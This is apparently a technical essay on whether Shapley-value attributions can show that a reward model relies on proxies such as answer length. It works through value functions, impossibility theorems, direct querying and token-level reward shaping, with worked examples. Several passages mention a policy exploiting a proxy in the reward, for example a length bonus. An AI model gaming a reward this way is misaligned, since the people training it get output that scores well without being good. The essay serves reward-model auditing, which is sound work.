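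These hybrids are harmless if the reward is exactly linear, because the same formula holds on and off the data. A neural network may behave differently off the data, because nothing in training constrained its scores there. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes inflated importance for correlated features as a known effect of evaluating a model on such inputs.

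Taufiq and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output equals the first feature. They made a second version that adds five times the second feature to the output, but only outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. Both versions had a test error of zero. At 500 points from the data, interventional attributions for the original model always gave more credit to the first feature. For the altered version, they gave more credit to the second feature at over half the points. Observational attributions were wrong even for the original model, giving more credit to the second feature at more than 30% of points although the model never uses it.

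Whether the interventional result for the altered version is a mistake depends on what the auditor wants to know. Changing only the second feature does change that model's output on some inputs, so the model relies on it in the sense that matters for reward models. The result is useful if a policy might reach those inputs and misleading if it won't. The attribution combines scores from ordinary and strange inputs into a single number, so an auditor cannot tell which of them produced the credit. Because interventional explanations depend on inputs that never occur, they can also be deliberately manipulated.

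### Credit that training spreads

Correlated features can share credit because training divides the weight between them, as well as because of the attribution method. Suppose q = l in every training pair, and a linear reward model starts with weights a on q and b on l both at zero. The two features affect the loss identically, so gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step and ends with a = b. Interventional attributions then give length half the total credit, which is correct because the model's score does rise if someone makes an answer longer without improving it. Observational attributions would also give length half the credit, but they would do the same for a model that ignored length.

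The division also depends on units. If length is on a scale ten times larger than quality, gradient descent also gives length a weight ten times larger, so length gets 99% of the combined effect.

Chen and colleagues compared the two ways of spreading credit in their gene study. They took activity measurements for 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of the genes at random to be causal. They simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those 40 measurements plus Gaussian noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of its weights and tends to keep one or a few genes from a correlated group. They ranked all the genes by average absolute Shapley value and counted how many of the 40 causal genes had appeared by each point down the list.

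The observational ranking found more of the causal genes than the interventional one, and both did better than chance. Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which also penalises squared weights and so tends to share weight among correlated genes. The interventional ranking then found more causal genes than it had with the Lasso, and did about as well as the observational ranking had with the Lasso. Estimating the quantities needed for the observational attributions took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

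The observational ranking's success at finding causal genes is a warning for anyone auditing a reward model. When the Lasso drops a causal gene and keeps a correlated one, the model relies on the gene it keeps as a proxy. The observational ranking finds more causal genes because it moves credit from such proxies to genes the model ignores. This helps a biologist find causes, but it makes the proxies harder for an auditor to find. Using the Elastic Net wouldn't solve the auditor's problem. A reward model trained that way might give a better list of everything related to quality, but it would also respond to more proxies.

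### Estimating the conditional distributions

To compute observational attributions, someone has to estimate how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions to consider, apart from the empty and the full one. The simplest approach treats the features as jointly Gaussian. An analyst estimates their means and covariances once. The expected value of an unknown feature j is then its mean m_j plus a weighted sum of how far the known features are from their own means:

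$$\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid x_S]=m_j+\sum_{k\in S} w_{jk}\,(x_k-m_k).$$

The weights are the coefficients of a linear regression of feature j on the features in S, and they follow from the covariances.

With two standardised features this reduces to the earlier rule that an answer of length l has an expected quality of ρl.

A Gaussian copula is less restrictive. It converts each feature's values to ranks and the ranks to Gaussian scores, samples the unknown features on that scale, and converts the samples back. Each feature keeps its own distribution, however skewed, and the Gaussian assumption applies only to the dependence between features.

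Aas and colleagues also propose an empirical method that takes values from real examples. It weights each example by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D measures how far the example is from x in the known features. When σ is small, only close matches get much weight, so the averages are noisy. Increasing σ gives more weight to poor matches, and as σ grows without limit the result becomes the interventional value. The method works well when only a few features are known, but close matches become scarce as more features are known. In a test with ten skewed features, Aas and colleagues therefore used it for coalitions of up to three features and the Gaussian method for larger ones. This combination had an average error of 0.20 in the Shapley values, compared with 0.31 for the empirical method alone, 0.38 for the Gaussian method alone and 1.18 for KernelSHAP.

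Instead of using these formulas, an auditor can train a generative model to fill in missing features, or a regression to predict the score directly from the features in S. The regression needs only a table of answers with their features and scores, so an auditor could estimate observational attributions for a reward model without access to it. This is practical, but it also confirms that the attributions contain no information about the model's scores outside that data.

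*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* tested these approaches on eight Gaussian features, with correlations between neighbouring features of up to 0.9. Methods that assumed the right distribution were usually the most accurate. If the distribution is unknown, the paper recommends a generative model or a regression of the same form as the model being explained. Interventional values approximated observational ones well when the features were independent, but were often the least accurate when correlation was high. Their error grows with correlation because they treat the features as independent, so the problem does not affect every estimator. Fitting a separate regression for each coalition did better relative to the other methods as correlation rose.

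The same pattern appeared in real data. Nobody knows the true Shapley values there, so the study measured how well each estimated v(S) predicted the model's actual output. This test can rank the methods without showing how close their estimates are to the true values. On measurements of abalone, a shellfish, with an average correlation of 0.89, the mean squared error was 8.7 for the interventional stand-in and about 1.2 for the best methods. On diabetes records with an average absolute correlation of 0.35, the errors were 0.20 and 0.13.

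Computation can be a serious obstacle for a large reward model. In the eight-feature simulations, methods that sample missing values called the model 15.9 million times to explain 250 predictions. That many calls are trivial for a linear formula but not for a language model. The regression methods needed scores for only the 1,000 training examples.

High correlation also slows the convergence of estimates that sample coalitions or feature orderings. Chen and colleagues tested this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1). When the features were independent, each feature's contribution was the same regardless of which features came before it, so the estimates were exact from the first sample. As correlation increased, the estimates needed more samples to converge. If only the second and third features are correlated, their exact attributions move from 2 and 3 towards 2.5 each as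 the correlation approaches 1.

The two-feature reward shows why this makes reliance hard to detect. For q = l = 1 and a + b = 1, length adds ρ more when it joins first than when it joins second, but length's credit differs by only 1 − ρ between a length-only and a quality-only reward. An auditor who samples orders at random needs 64 orders at ρ = 0.8, and about 39,000 at ρ = 0.99, for that difference to be four times the standard error of her estimate. With two features she would compute both orders instead, but with dozens she would have to sample.

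Estimates under both value functions vary randomly from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the estimation for 79 patients in a diabetes dataset and compared pairs of runs. The three highest-ranked features were the same in 83.9% of comparisons for observational attributions and 77.0% for interventional ones. Repeating a run reveals this noise, but not bias from a wrong model of the conditional distributions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that *shapr* does not provide confidence intervals with established coverage for its observational estimates. A difference like that between 0.495 and 0.505 would be hard to defend without such intervals.

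### What the compromises change

Aas and colleagues suggest clustering correlated features and reporting the sum of their credits to make the attributions easier to read. In the two-feature reward, this removes the disagreement between the value functions, since quality and length together get aq + bl under either one. But the sum doesn't distinguish reliance on quality from reliance on length, and an auditor of reward models wants to tell these apart.

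Manifold-restricted values, from Taufiq and colleagues, keep the features separate, but an auditor must decide which inputs count as plausible, for example by training a classifier to recognise realistic ones. In the experiment with two correlated features, these attributions gave more credit to the unused second feature than to the first at 4% of points. For the version of the model altered outside the data, they did so at about 10% of points, compared with over half for interventional attributions.

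The advantage fades as correlation rises. With the 95% ellipse as the plausible region, the credit to length under the quality-only reward is 0.22 at ρ = 0.8 but 0.48 at ρ = 0.99, almost the observational figure. At ρ = 0.99, the ellipse is so thin that fixing the length nearly fixes the quality. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses accuracy when the data fill little of the input space. They also prove that an unused feature gets zero credit if the plausible region is a box, with a separate range for each feature. That guarantee helps little here because a box wide enough to hold the data also includes long, low-quality answers.

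Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, require knowing which features cause which. An unused correlate gets credit only if changing it would change a feature that the model uses. Length might raise quality or quality might raise length, as discussed earlier, but both might also result from a common cause, such as the writer's effort. In that case, making an answer longer would not change its quality, so length gets no credit under the quality-only reward, however strong the correlation.

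Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues, also use causal knowledge. They keep the observational value function but, as Kumar and colleagues explain, drop the symmetry axiom and can average only over orders in which causes are added before their effects. If quality causes length, quality is always added first and gets all the credit that the two could share. Length gets nothing under the quality-only reward, as an auditor would want. But under the length-only reward, length gets only 0.2 at ρ = 0.8, and quality, which the model does not use, gets 0.8. Kumar and colleagues consider the results' sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

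The table shows the credit to length for an answer with q = l = 1 as ρ approaches 1.

| Value function | Extra knowledge needed | Quality-only reward | Length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | None | 0 | 1 |
| Observational | Conditional distributions | ½ | ½ |
| Restricted to the 95% ellipse | Which inputs are plausible | ½ | ½ |
| Causal, length raises quality | Causal structure | ½ | 1 |
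| Causal, quality raises length | Causal structure | 0 | ½ |
| Causal, common cause | Causal structure | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, length first | Causal order and conditional distributions | 1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, quality first | Causal order and conditional distributions | 0 | 0 |

Asymmetric values are the same for both rewards in this limit, whichever feature is added first, because they still depend only on scores on the data. Interventional and causal values can differ between the two rewards, but only because they use scores for feature combinations that don't occur in the data.

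Chen and colleagues also suggest describing the inputs by independent factors, so that the two main value functions agree. In the two-feature reward, we can replace length with excess length, e = l − ρq, the part of length that quality does not predict. The reward becomes (a + ρb)q + be, and both value functions give excess length a credit of be. This credit is zero for every answer if the reward ignores length, and nonzero for almost every answer otherwise. But excess length shrinks as the correlation rises. Its standard deviation is 0.6 at ρ = 0.8, 0.14 at ρ = 0.99, and zero at ρ = 1, where the test is impossible. The approach also requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model, and developers who had a good one would have less need for a reward model.

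## Why an attribution score does not settle whether the reward depends on a feature

Most of the problems so far came from correlation between features, but an attribution can mislead even when the reward has only one input. In that case, efficiency requires the feature's attribution to equal the difference between the answer's score and the average score over the baseline, so every method that satisfies efficiency returns the same number.

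Suppose the reward is r = l², where l is the length of an answer, and the baseline is uniform on (−1, 1). The average reward is then 1/3. An answer with l = 0.577 also scores 1/3, so length gets an attribution of zero. But the slope of the reward at that point is 1.15, so a policy could increase its reward by writing slightly longer answers.

Suppose the reward is 0 when l is negative and 1 otherwise. The average reward is 0.5 and an answer with l = 0.8 scores 1, so length gets an attribution of 0.5, but small changes to this answer's length don't change its score.

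The sign of an attribution can also mislead readers about how the output would change if the feature increased. Kumar and colleagues use the function f = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x gets an attribution of +2. But f is at its maximum there, so raising x would lower the output. Similarly, a reward can use the right feature in the wrong way even when its attributions seem correct.

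In each case the attribution compares the answer with the baseline, while reliance is about how the reward changes when someone edits the answer. Interventional values give an unused feature exactly zero, so a nonzero value, if computed exactly, proves that the reward depends on the feature for some inputs. It doesn't prove that the reward responds to the feature near this answer, or show in which direction. A value of zero doesn't by itself show whether the reward depends on the feature.

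In an analysis of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, Liu and colleagues (2021) took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote this analysis in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, and their theorem shows that such a value gives little support for that conclusion when the model is at all flexible.

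### The impossibility theorem

The theorem treats an audit as a hypothesis test. An auditor picks an answer x, a feature such as length, and a radius δ. She tests two hypotheses about how the reward responds when that feature changes by up to δ and everything else stays fixed. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the reward stays flat, and the alternative that it rises. She sees the attributions for x and may use any rule, including a random one, to decide whether to reject the null.

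The specificity of her rule is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects the null. Both are worst-case values, the lowest over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

The result covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for efficiency, so the attributions must sum to the model's score minus the average score over the baseline. Linearity is narrower here than in Shapley's axioms and requires only that, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth models. Observational Shapley values don't satisfy linearity when features are correlated.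 Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for observational values but leave it to future work.

The result also requires two conditions. First, the baseline must sometimes give the feature a value outside the neighbourhood the auditor asks about. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave as hypothesised near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and for them the attributions do reveal how the model behaves.

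Under these conditions, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

An auditor who ignored the attributions and rejected the null at random with probability τ would have a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which meets the bound exactly. If a rule based on the attributions catches reliance at least 90% of the time for every model that relies on the feature, it also raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some model that doesn't.

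The proof constructs models that differ near the answer but have the same attribution. If a reward depends only on length, then by completeness and linearity, the credit to length is the score at the answer's length minus the average score over the baseline. The reward's behaviour near the answer fixes the first term but not the second, so changing the reward elsewhere can give the average any desired value. The table gives an example for an answer at l = 0.5, with a baseline uniform on (−1, 1) and a neighbourhood from 0.3 to 0.7.

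| Reward | Slope near l = 0.5 | Attribution to length |
|---|---|---|
| l everywhere | 1 | 0.5 |
| l above 0.3; slope of −0.18 below 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 above 0.3; slope of 1.18 below 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0 | 0 |

Every other feature gets zero in all four rows, so the other attributions can't help tell the rewards apart. Any rule based on the attributions must therefore treat the first and third rewards alike, since both give 0.5, and the second and fourth alike, since both give 0. The rewards are also plausible. A reward model could easily learn the third, for example, which penalises short answers but doesn't depend on length once an answer is long enough.

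In a corollary, Bilodeau and colleagues apply the bound to spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The null hypothesis is that the score doesn't change when the feature increases by up to δ, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. The same bound holds for testing whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the score.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This is loose, since interventional Shapley values satisfy both of the properties involved. But an auditor cannot use a method with those properties to determine whether the reward depends on a feature.

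### Why the gradient escapes, for very small changes

The plain gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each feature at the answer itself. It isn't complete and uses no baseline, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For a small enough change, the slope predicts the change in score almost exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient-based test can then have perfect sensitivity and specificity in distinguishing a model whose score changes by more than δε from one whose score changes by at most half that. The bound still applies to Shapley values and integrated gradients, however small the neighbourhood, because they also depend on scores at distant baseline inputs.

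A gradient predicts the effect of a change in a feature only if the change is small enough, and how small depends on the model. Suppose a reward is r = l + 0.001 sin(5000l), where l is the answer's length. The reward stays within 0.001 of the straight line r = l, but its slope is 6 at l = 0 and about −4 at l = 0.0006. An auditor who used the gradient at the second point would conclude that longer answers score less, although adding 0.1 to the length adds about 0.1 to the score.

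*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) develops this kind of example into a general theory. The auditor's prior knowledge and the model's output at x leave a set of functions that the model could be. In this theory, an explanation is informative if the functions that also match it form a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels. Gradients fail this test if the model could be any differentiable function, and interventional Shapley values fail it if the model could be any decision tree.

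The same explanations become informative under stronger assumptions. Gradients are informative for functions with small slope and curvature, and Shapley values for shallow trees. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around x. For a large reward model, that smoothness or stability would first have to be established by some method other than attribution. An answer's length also changes by whole words, so even a perfect gradient describes changes smaller than any a writer can make.

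### From the worst case to trained networks

One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A single problematic model is enough to ruin a rule's specificity, and training may rarely produce such models.

Bilodeau and colleagues first average over a simple family of rewards, a·lⁿ − l, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, an answer at l = 1 and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the attribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in 31% of draws. For the family as a whole, the paper shows that with suitable baselines the signs disagree between a quarter and a half of the time. Using the attribution to predict the sign of the slope is therefore better than guessing, but this family has only one free parameter.

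They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables covering wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in *E. coli* and abalone ages. Three were image collections of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples. The ten networks reached similar accuracy. They examined every non-categorical feature in the tables and a sample of ten pixels in the images.

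To measure how a network behaved, they made 20 copies of each example, varying one feature over a range of ±10% of its spread in the data. The first task was to say whether raising the feature increased the average output more than lowering it did. The second was to say whether the network was sensitive to the feature, meaning that the output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. For each task, they applied 40 thresholds to the attribution, or to its absolute value in the second task, and plotted an ROC curve, which shows the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Random guessing gives the diagonal.

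| Method | How they computed it | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | KernelSHAP for tables; hiding blocks of pixels for images | Mostly near guessing | Near guessing |
| Integrated gradients | 20 steps from a baseline of all zeros or of each feature's minimum | Mostly near guessing; the zero baseline was usually worse | Near guessing |
| Gradient | Exact slope at the example | Well above guessing on some tasks | Near guessing |
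| SmoothGrad | Average slope over 100 noisy copies | Well above guessing on some tasks | Near guessing |
| LIME | Linear model fitted to 100 nearby points | Well above guessing on some tasks | Near guessing |

Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simple enough for the slope at one point to describe the surrounding region. They got similar results when they varied the range from 1% to 50% of the spread, so the poor performance of Shapley values doesn't depend on a very narrow definition of "nearby".

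The image results are weaker evidence about proxies. Few people want to know whether a classifier depends on a single pixel, and software that hides blocks of pixels is poorly suited to testing that. Image studies with planted features, such as a visible tag, are closer to what an auditor would ask. The networks were also ordinary predictors with no known flaw, and 20 examples per dataset is a small sample. Still, the tabular results undercut the argument that training removes the problem, because those networks were small and had few inputs, which should have made attribution easiest.

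### Querying the model directly

An auditor can test whether the reward depends on a feature by changing the feature and checking whether the reward changes. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the simplest version of this test. The auditor draws n random values of the feature within the range of interest, computes the answer's reward with each, and reports reliance if any reward differs from the original. If the reward is constant over that range, the test never reports reliance, so its specificity is 1.

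Its sensitivity depends on how abruptly the score can change. If moving the feature by one unit changes the score by at most L, then a change of ε at one point implies some change within ε/L on either side of it, and the probability that at least one of n draws lands there is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}.$$

For L = 1, a range δ of 0.05 and a change ε of 0.01, each draw has a 40% chance of landing close enough to detect the change, so five draws detect it 92% of the time. If the change happens only at the very edge of the range, half of the region that is close enough lies outside the range, and the auditor needs eleven draws. The impossibility theorem for attributions still holds when the models obey a limit on L, so the limit alone does not explain why the auditor can detect the change.

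The number of scores needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may matter only in combination. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a draw has to land close enough in all ten at once. The chance of that is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 9,500, so 90% sensitivity takes about 22,000 scores. Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. Both figures assume that the sensitive region lies well inside the range. If it were in a corner, it would be 1,024 times smaller, and the test would need about 1,024 times as many scores.

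An auditor who already suspects a particular proxy rarely needs such a search. In the tabular experiments, KernelSHAP combined 100 background examples with 500 coalitions, or up to 50,000 model evaluations per example. The direct check that served as the ground truth used 20 evaluations per feature, so it took less computation than the attribution, which failed to predict its result. With text, the direct check has less of an advantage because someone has to write the changed answer.

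### Averages over many answers

The theorem's other limitation is that its rules use the attributions for only one answer. Auditors usually average absolute attributions over many answers, which helps. For r = l² with the uniform baseline, the attribution is zero at l = 0.577, but its average absolute value is 0.26. For any reward with one feature, the average absolute attribution can be zero only if the reward is constant on the data.

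With two features, a function can depend on a feature whose attribution is zero at every data point. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines whether a small average attribution means that a model can do without a feature. An auditor assumes it does when they conclude that a reward model ignores length because length is at the bottom of a ranking. The paper's counterexample has two features whose values lie on a ring in the plane. The function varies with the first feature on the ring, yet that feature's interventional attribution is zero at every point of the ring. Bhattacharjee et al. found the function by linear programming, which works because attributions are linear in the function's values. They divided the plane into cells, required zero attributions on the ring, and solved for values in the empty cells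 that made this possible.

The following example works the same way and can be checked by hand. Suppose poor answers always have 100 or 200 words, good answers always have 300 or 400, and these four kinds of answer are equally common. The table gives the reward for each combination of quality and length, with brackets around combinations that never occur.

| | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | 400 words |
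|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 2 | (4) | (−2) |
| Good | (8) | (2) | 4 | 6 |

For a poor answer of 100 words, if length enters the calculation first, the average reward rises from 3 for all answers to 4 for 100 words over the two quality levels. If length enters after quality, the average falls from 1 for poor answers to 0. These changes of +1 and −1 average to zero, which is length's Shapley value. It is also zero for the other three kinds of real answer. All the credit goes to quality, although lengthening a poor answer from 100 words to 200, or a good one from 300 to 400, adds 2 points.

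The scores in brackets make this cancellation possible, but an analyst can detect it by computing attributions for the four bracketed combinations, where the attribution to length is always 2 or −2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend computing and averaging attributions on the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. An analyst can sample from it by shuffling each column of the data table separately. In the example, using the extended distribution raises the average absolute attribution to length from 0 to 1.

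A feature's attribution is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model doesn't depend on that feature there. For small but nonzero attributions, suppose the model has d features and an output between 0 and 1, and the feature's average absolute attribution on the extended distribution is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP's output, even if that output isn't close to the true Shapley values.

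The guarantee is loose even when attributions are small. With ten features and an average attribution of 0.001, the bound on the squared error is 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A constant prediction of 0.5 matches any score on that scale with a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if the average attribution is below 0.0025. The error is also averaged over shuffled examples, which have the same drawbacks as the hybrids discussed earlier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say that better methods exist for eliminating features.

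Rankings by average attribution can also change from one training run to the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the top feature in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its theorem is about whether rankings stay stable when features are correlated, while the similarly named theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues is about what an attribution implies about a single model.

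### Features that interact

Even a correct attribution compresses a feature's effects into one number, which loses information when the effect of one feature depends on another. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent features that each average zero. Under both value functions, a coalition has zero value unless it contains every feature, so all the features get equal credit whatever their values. For example, if r = q·l and an answer has quality q = 0.1 and length l = 3, the reward is 0.3 and each feature gets 0.15. But raising quality by 0.1 would double the reward, while raising length by 0.1 would add only 0.01.

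Kumar and colleagues object to the additive part of the linearity axiom, arguing that the sum of two games has no especially meaningful interpretation. This objection is weaker for reward models, since developers do add rewards together, but an additive summary still describes additive models best.

*Shapley Residuals*, a follow-up by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, gives a case where interaction hides reliance completely. An invented admissions rule computes f = g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. It admits applicants with a positive score. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, yet her attributions for gender and department are both 0. Her gender attribution is 0 because gender adds 1 to her score if it is included first and subtracts 1 if it is included second, and these contributions cancel. A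 man who applies to the same department scores 2 and is admitted. Averaging the absolute attributions across applicants would reveal the reliance, since the average for gender is 1 if the four kinds of applicant are equally common.

But averaging doesn't recover the size of an effect at a particular input. The functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both equal 3 at the point (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent with mean zero, each feature gets an attribution of 1 in both functions at that point. Raising x₂ by 0.1 from there adds 0.1 to the first function and 0.2 to the second. *Shapley Sets* (2023) also uses the second function, and proposes crediting x₂ and x₃ jointly. Joint credit would describe the function better, but if x₂ were correctness and x₃ were length, it would no longer separate the proxy from the intended quality.

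Kumar and colleagues instead keep the individual attributions and measure what they leave out. In the second function, x₁ adds 1 to every coalition, while x₂ adds 0 to coalitions without x₃ and 2 to coalitions with it. Both features have a Shapley value of 1, even though x₂ never adds 1 to a coalition. The Shapley residual measures how far a feature's contributions are from those in a game without interactions. It is zero for x₁ and positive for x₂ and x₃, so an analyst should not read the attributions of x₂ and x₃ as the effect of changing them.

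The exact calculation requires the value of every coalition, so it is practical only for a few players. The result also depends on the value function. With the observational version, even a linear reward has nonzero residuals when its features are correlated, and these residuals grow in proportion to the correlation. An auditor who wants to know whether length interacts with correctness in the reward model itself therefore needs the interventional version.

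## Tokens, spans or attributes as the units of credit

In most of the examples so far, the players were numbers in a table, such as the length and quality of an answer. A language reward model instead reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Length, tone and agreement with the user are properties of the whole text, not separate inputs. An auditor can therefore give credit either to the pieces of text the model reads or to the attributes people worry about.

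### Tokens as players

Two methods from 2025 compute Shapley values on language reward models, and both use them to train policies rather than to audit the reward model. In ordinary training, the policy gets a score only after its last token, so it is hard to learn which of several hundred choices led to the score. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead spreads the score over the tokens.

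Each token is a player. To evaluate a coalition, the method replaces every absent token with a mask symbol and scores the resulting text. Koo and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I like apples" and invented scores for its eight masked versions.

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
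| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

Adding "I" raises the score by 0.3 when no other token is present, by 0.4 when only "like" is present, by 0.1 when only "apples" is, and by 0.4 when both are. In a random order of joining, "I" comes first a third of the time and last a third of the time, and it follows "like" alone or "apples" alone a sixth of the time each:

$$\phi_{\text{I}}=\tfrac13(0.3)+\tfrac16(0.4)+\tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac13(0.4)\approx 0.32.$$

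The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". Before rounding, the three values sum to 2.1, the score of the full sentence.

Koo and colleagues convert these values into rewards for the policy by applying a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one, and then multiplying each share by the total score. In the example the shares are 21%, 29% and 50%, so the tokens get 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. If the total score is positive, even a token with a negative Shapley value gets a positive reward. If the total is negative, the token with the highest Shapley value gets the largest penalty. The shaped rewards may help training, but they are not a reliable explanation of the score.

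They then mix these rewards with the original reward and with token scores from other methods, such as LIME. They set the weights of the mixture over 25 short training runs using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, ordinary training reached an average reward of 5.94 and a length-adjusted win rate of 48.7% against the starting model. Shapley-based rewards with a fixed weight reached 5.91 and 54.0%, and a tuned mixture of Shapley and LIME reached 6.58 and 56.3%. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, the fixed-weight Shapley rewards did worse than ordinary training (53.8% against 57.6%), while the tuned mixture won 64.8% of comparisons.

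### Phrases and sentences as players

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, let the size of the players depend on the length of the reply. The players are tokens in very short replies, phrases from a grammatical parse in medium ones, and sentences in long ones. The value of a coalition is

$$v(S)=r(x,y_S),$$

where x is the prompt and y_S is the reply with the units in S in their original places and blanks everywhere else. The policy receives each unit's credit when it finishes writing that unit, and negative credit stays negative.

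In one example, the policy continues a film review that begins "While some scenes were". "Moving" has an attribution of 4.0 and "powerful" has 2.2, while the words in "disturbing to sit through" total −3.2. These attributions are easy to interpret because the reward model is a sentiment classifier, and much of a review's sentiment comes from particular words. Length and agreement with the user don't come from particular words in this way.

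To save computation, Cao and colleagues use Owen values, which reduce the number of scores needed for N units from 2ᴺ to roughly N². They correctly describe Owen values as an approximation of Shapley values. Koo and colleagues also use Owen values but state that they provably equal Shapley values, which is not true in general. If "like" and "apples" form a group in the earlier example, the Owen values are 0.35, 0.60 and 1.15, while the Shapley values are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. Using larger units also saves computation. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases.

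The table gives the average reward on test prompts.

| Task | Reward at the end only | Reward spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Language models acting as judges preferred SCAR's output to that of ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions.

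These results show that the policy learns better from the spread reward, but not that the reward model rewards the right things. By efficiency, the credits for a reply sum to its original score, which Cao and colleagues use to prove that the best policy is unchanged. Efficiency also means that the policy still receives any reward due to a proxy in full. If a reward model scores long replies 3 points too high, the credits for a long reply include those 3 points, and a policy that learns faster may exploit them sooner. The rewards in the table cannot reveal this problem because they come from the same reward model that trained the policies. The judges' preferences are better evidence, provided the judges don't share the bias.

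### What a length reward looks like in token attributions

Neither paper tests how a length bias would appear in its attributions, but we can calculate this for a simple reward without running an experiment.

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 points for a correct answer and 0.01 for every token. A correct reply of 300 tokens scores 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0, so length accounts for 60% of the reward. Suppose also that one token, such as a city's name, states the answer.

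If absent tokens are deleted, each token adds 0.01 to any coalition it joins, and the answer token adds another 2.0, so the answer token gets 2.01 and every other token gets 0.01. On a heat map the answer would be 201 times as bright as any other token, and a reader would probably conclude that the model rewards correctness. The attributions still include the full reward for length, but it is split across 300 tokens, and each share is small enough to look like noise.

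If absent tokens are masked and the model still counts the masks toward length, every coalition has a length of 300. The baseline, which is the score of a fully masked reply, then includes the 3.0 points for length. The answer token gets 2.00 and every other token gets zero, so the attributions don't show the effect of length.

SCAR uses blanks but sets the empty coalition's value to 0 instead of scoring a blank reply. If the model counts the blanks, the first unit to join gets the 3.0 points. Each of the 300 tokens is first equally often, so each gets 0.01 on average.

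| Treatment of absent tokens | Baseline | Answer token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| Masked but still counted | 3.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Masked but still counted, empty coalition set to 0 | 0 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

The first and third rows match only by coincidence. In the third, the 0.01 is each token's equal share of the score a blank reply would get, whatever the reason for that score. Adding 30 to all the scores for this prompt would raise every token's credit by 0.1 without changing any predicted preference.

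Even with deletion, the attributions do not show how the model rewards length. Suppose it adds all 3.0 points once a reply reaches 250 tokens. All 300 tokens play the same role in reaching that threshold, so by symmetry each still gets 0.01. Cutting ten tokens from the reply would lower its score by 0.1 points under a reward of 0.01 per token, but would not change it under the threshold reward.

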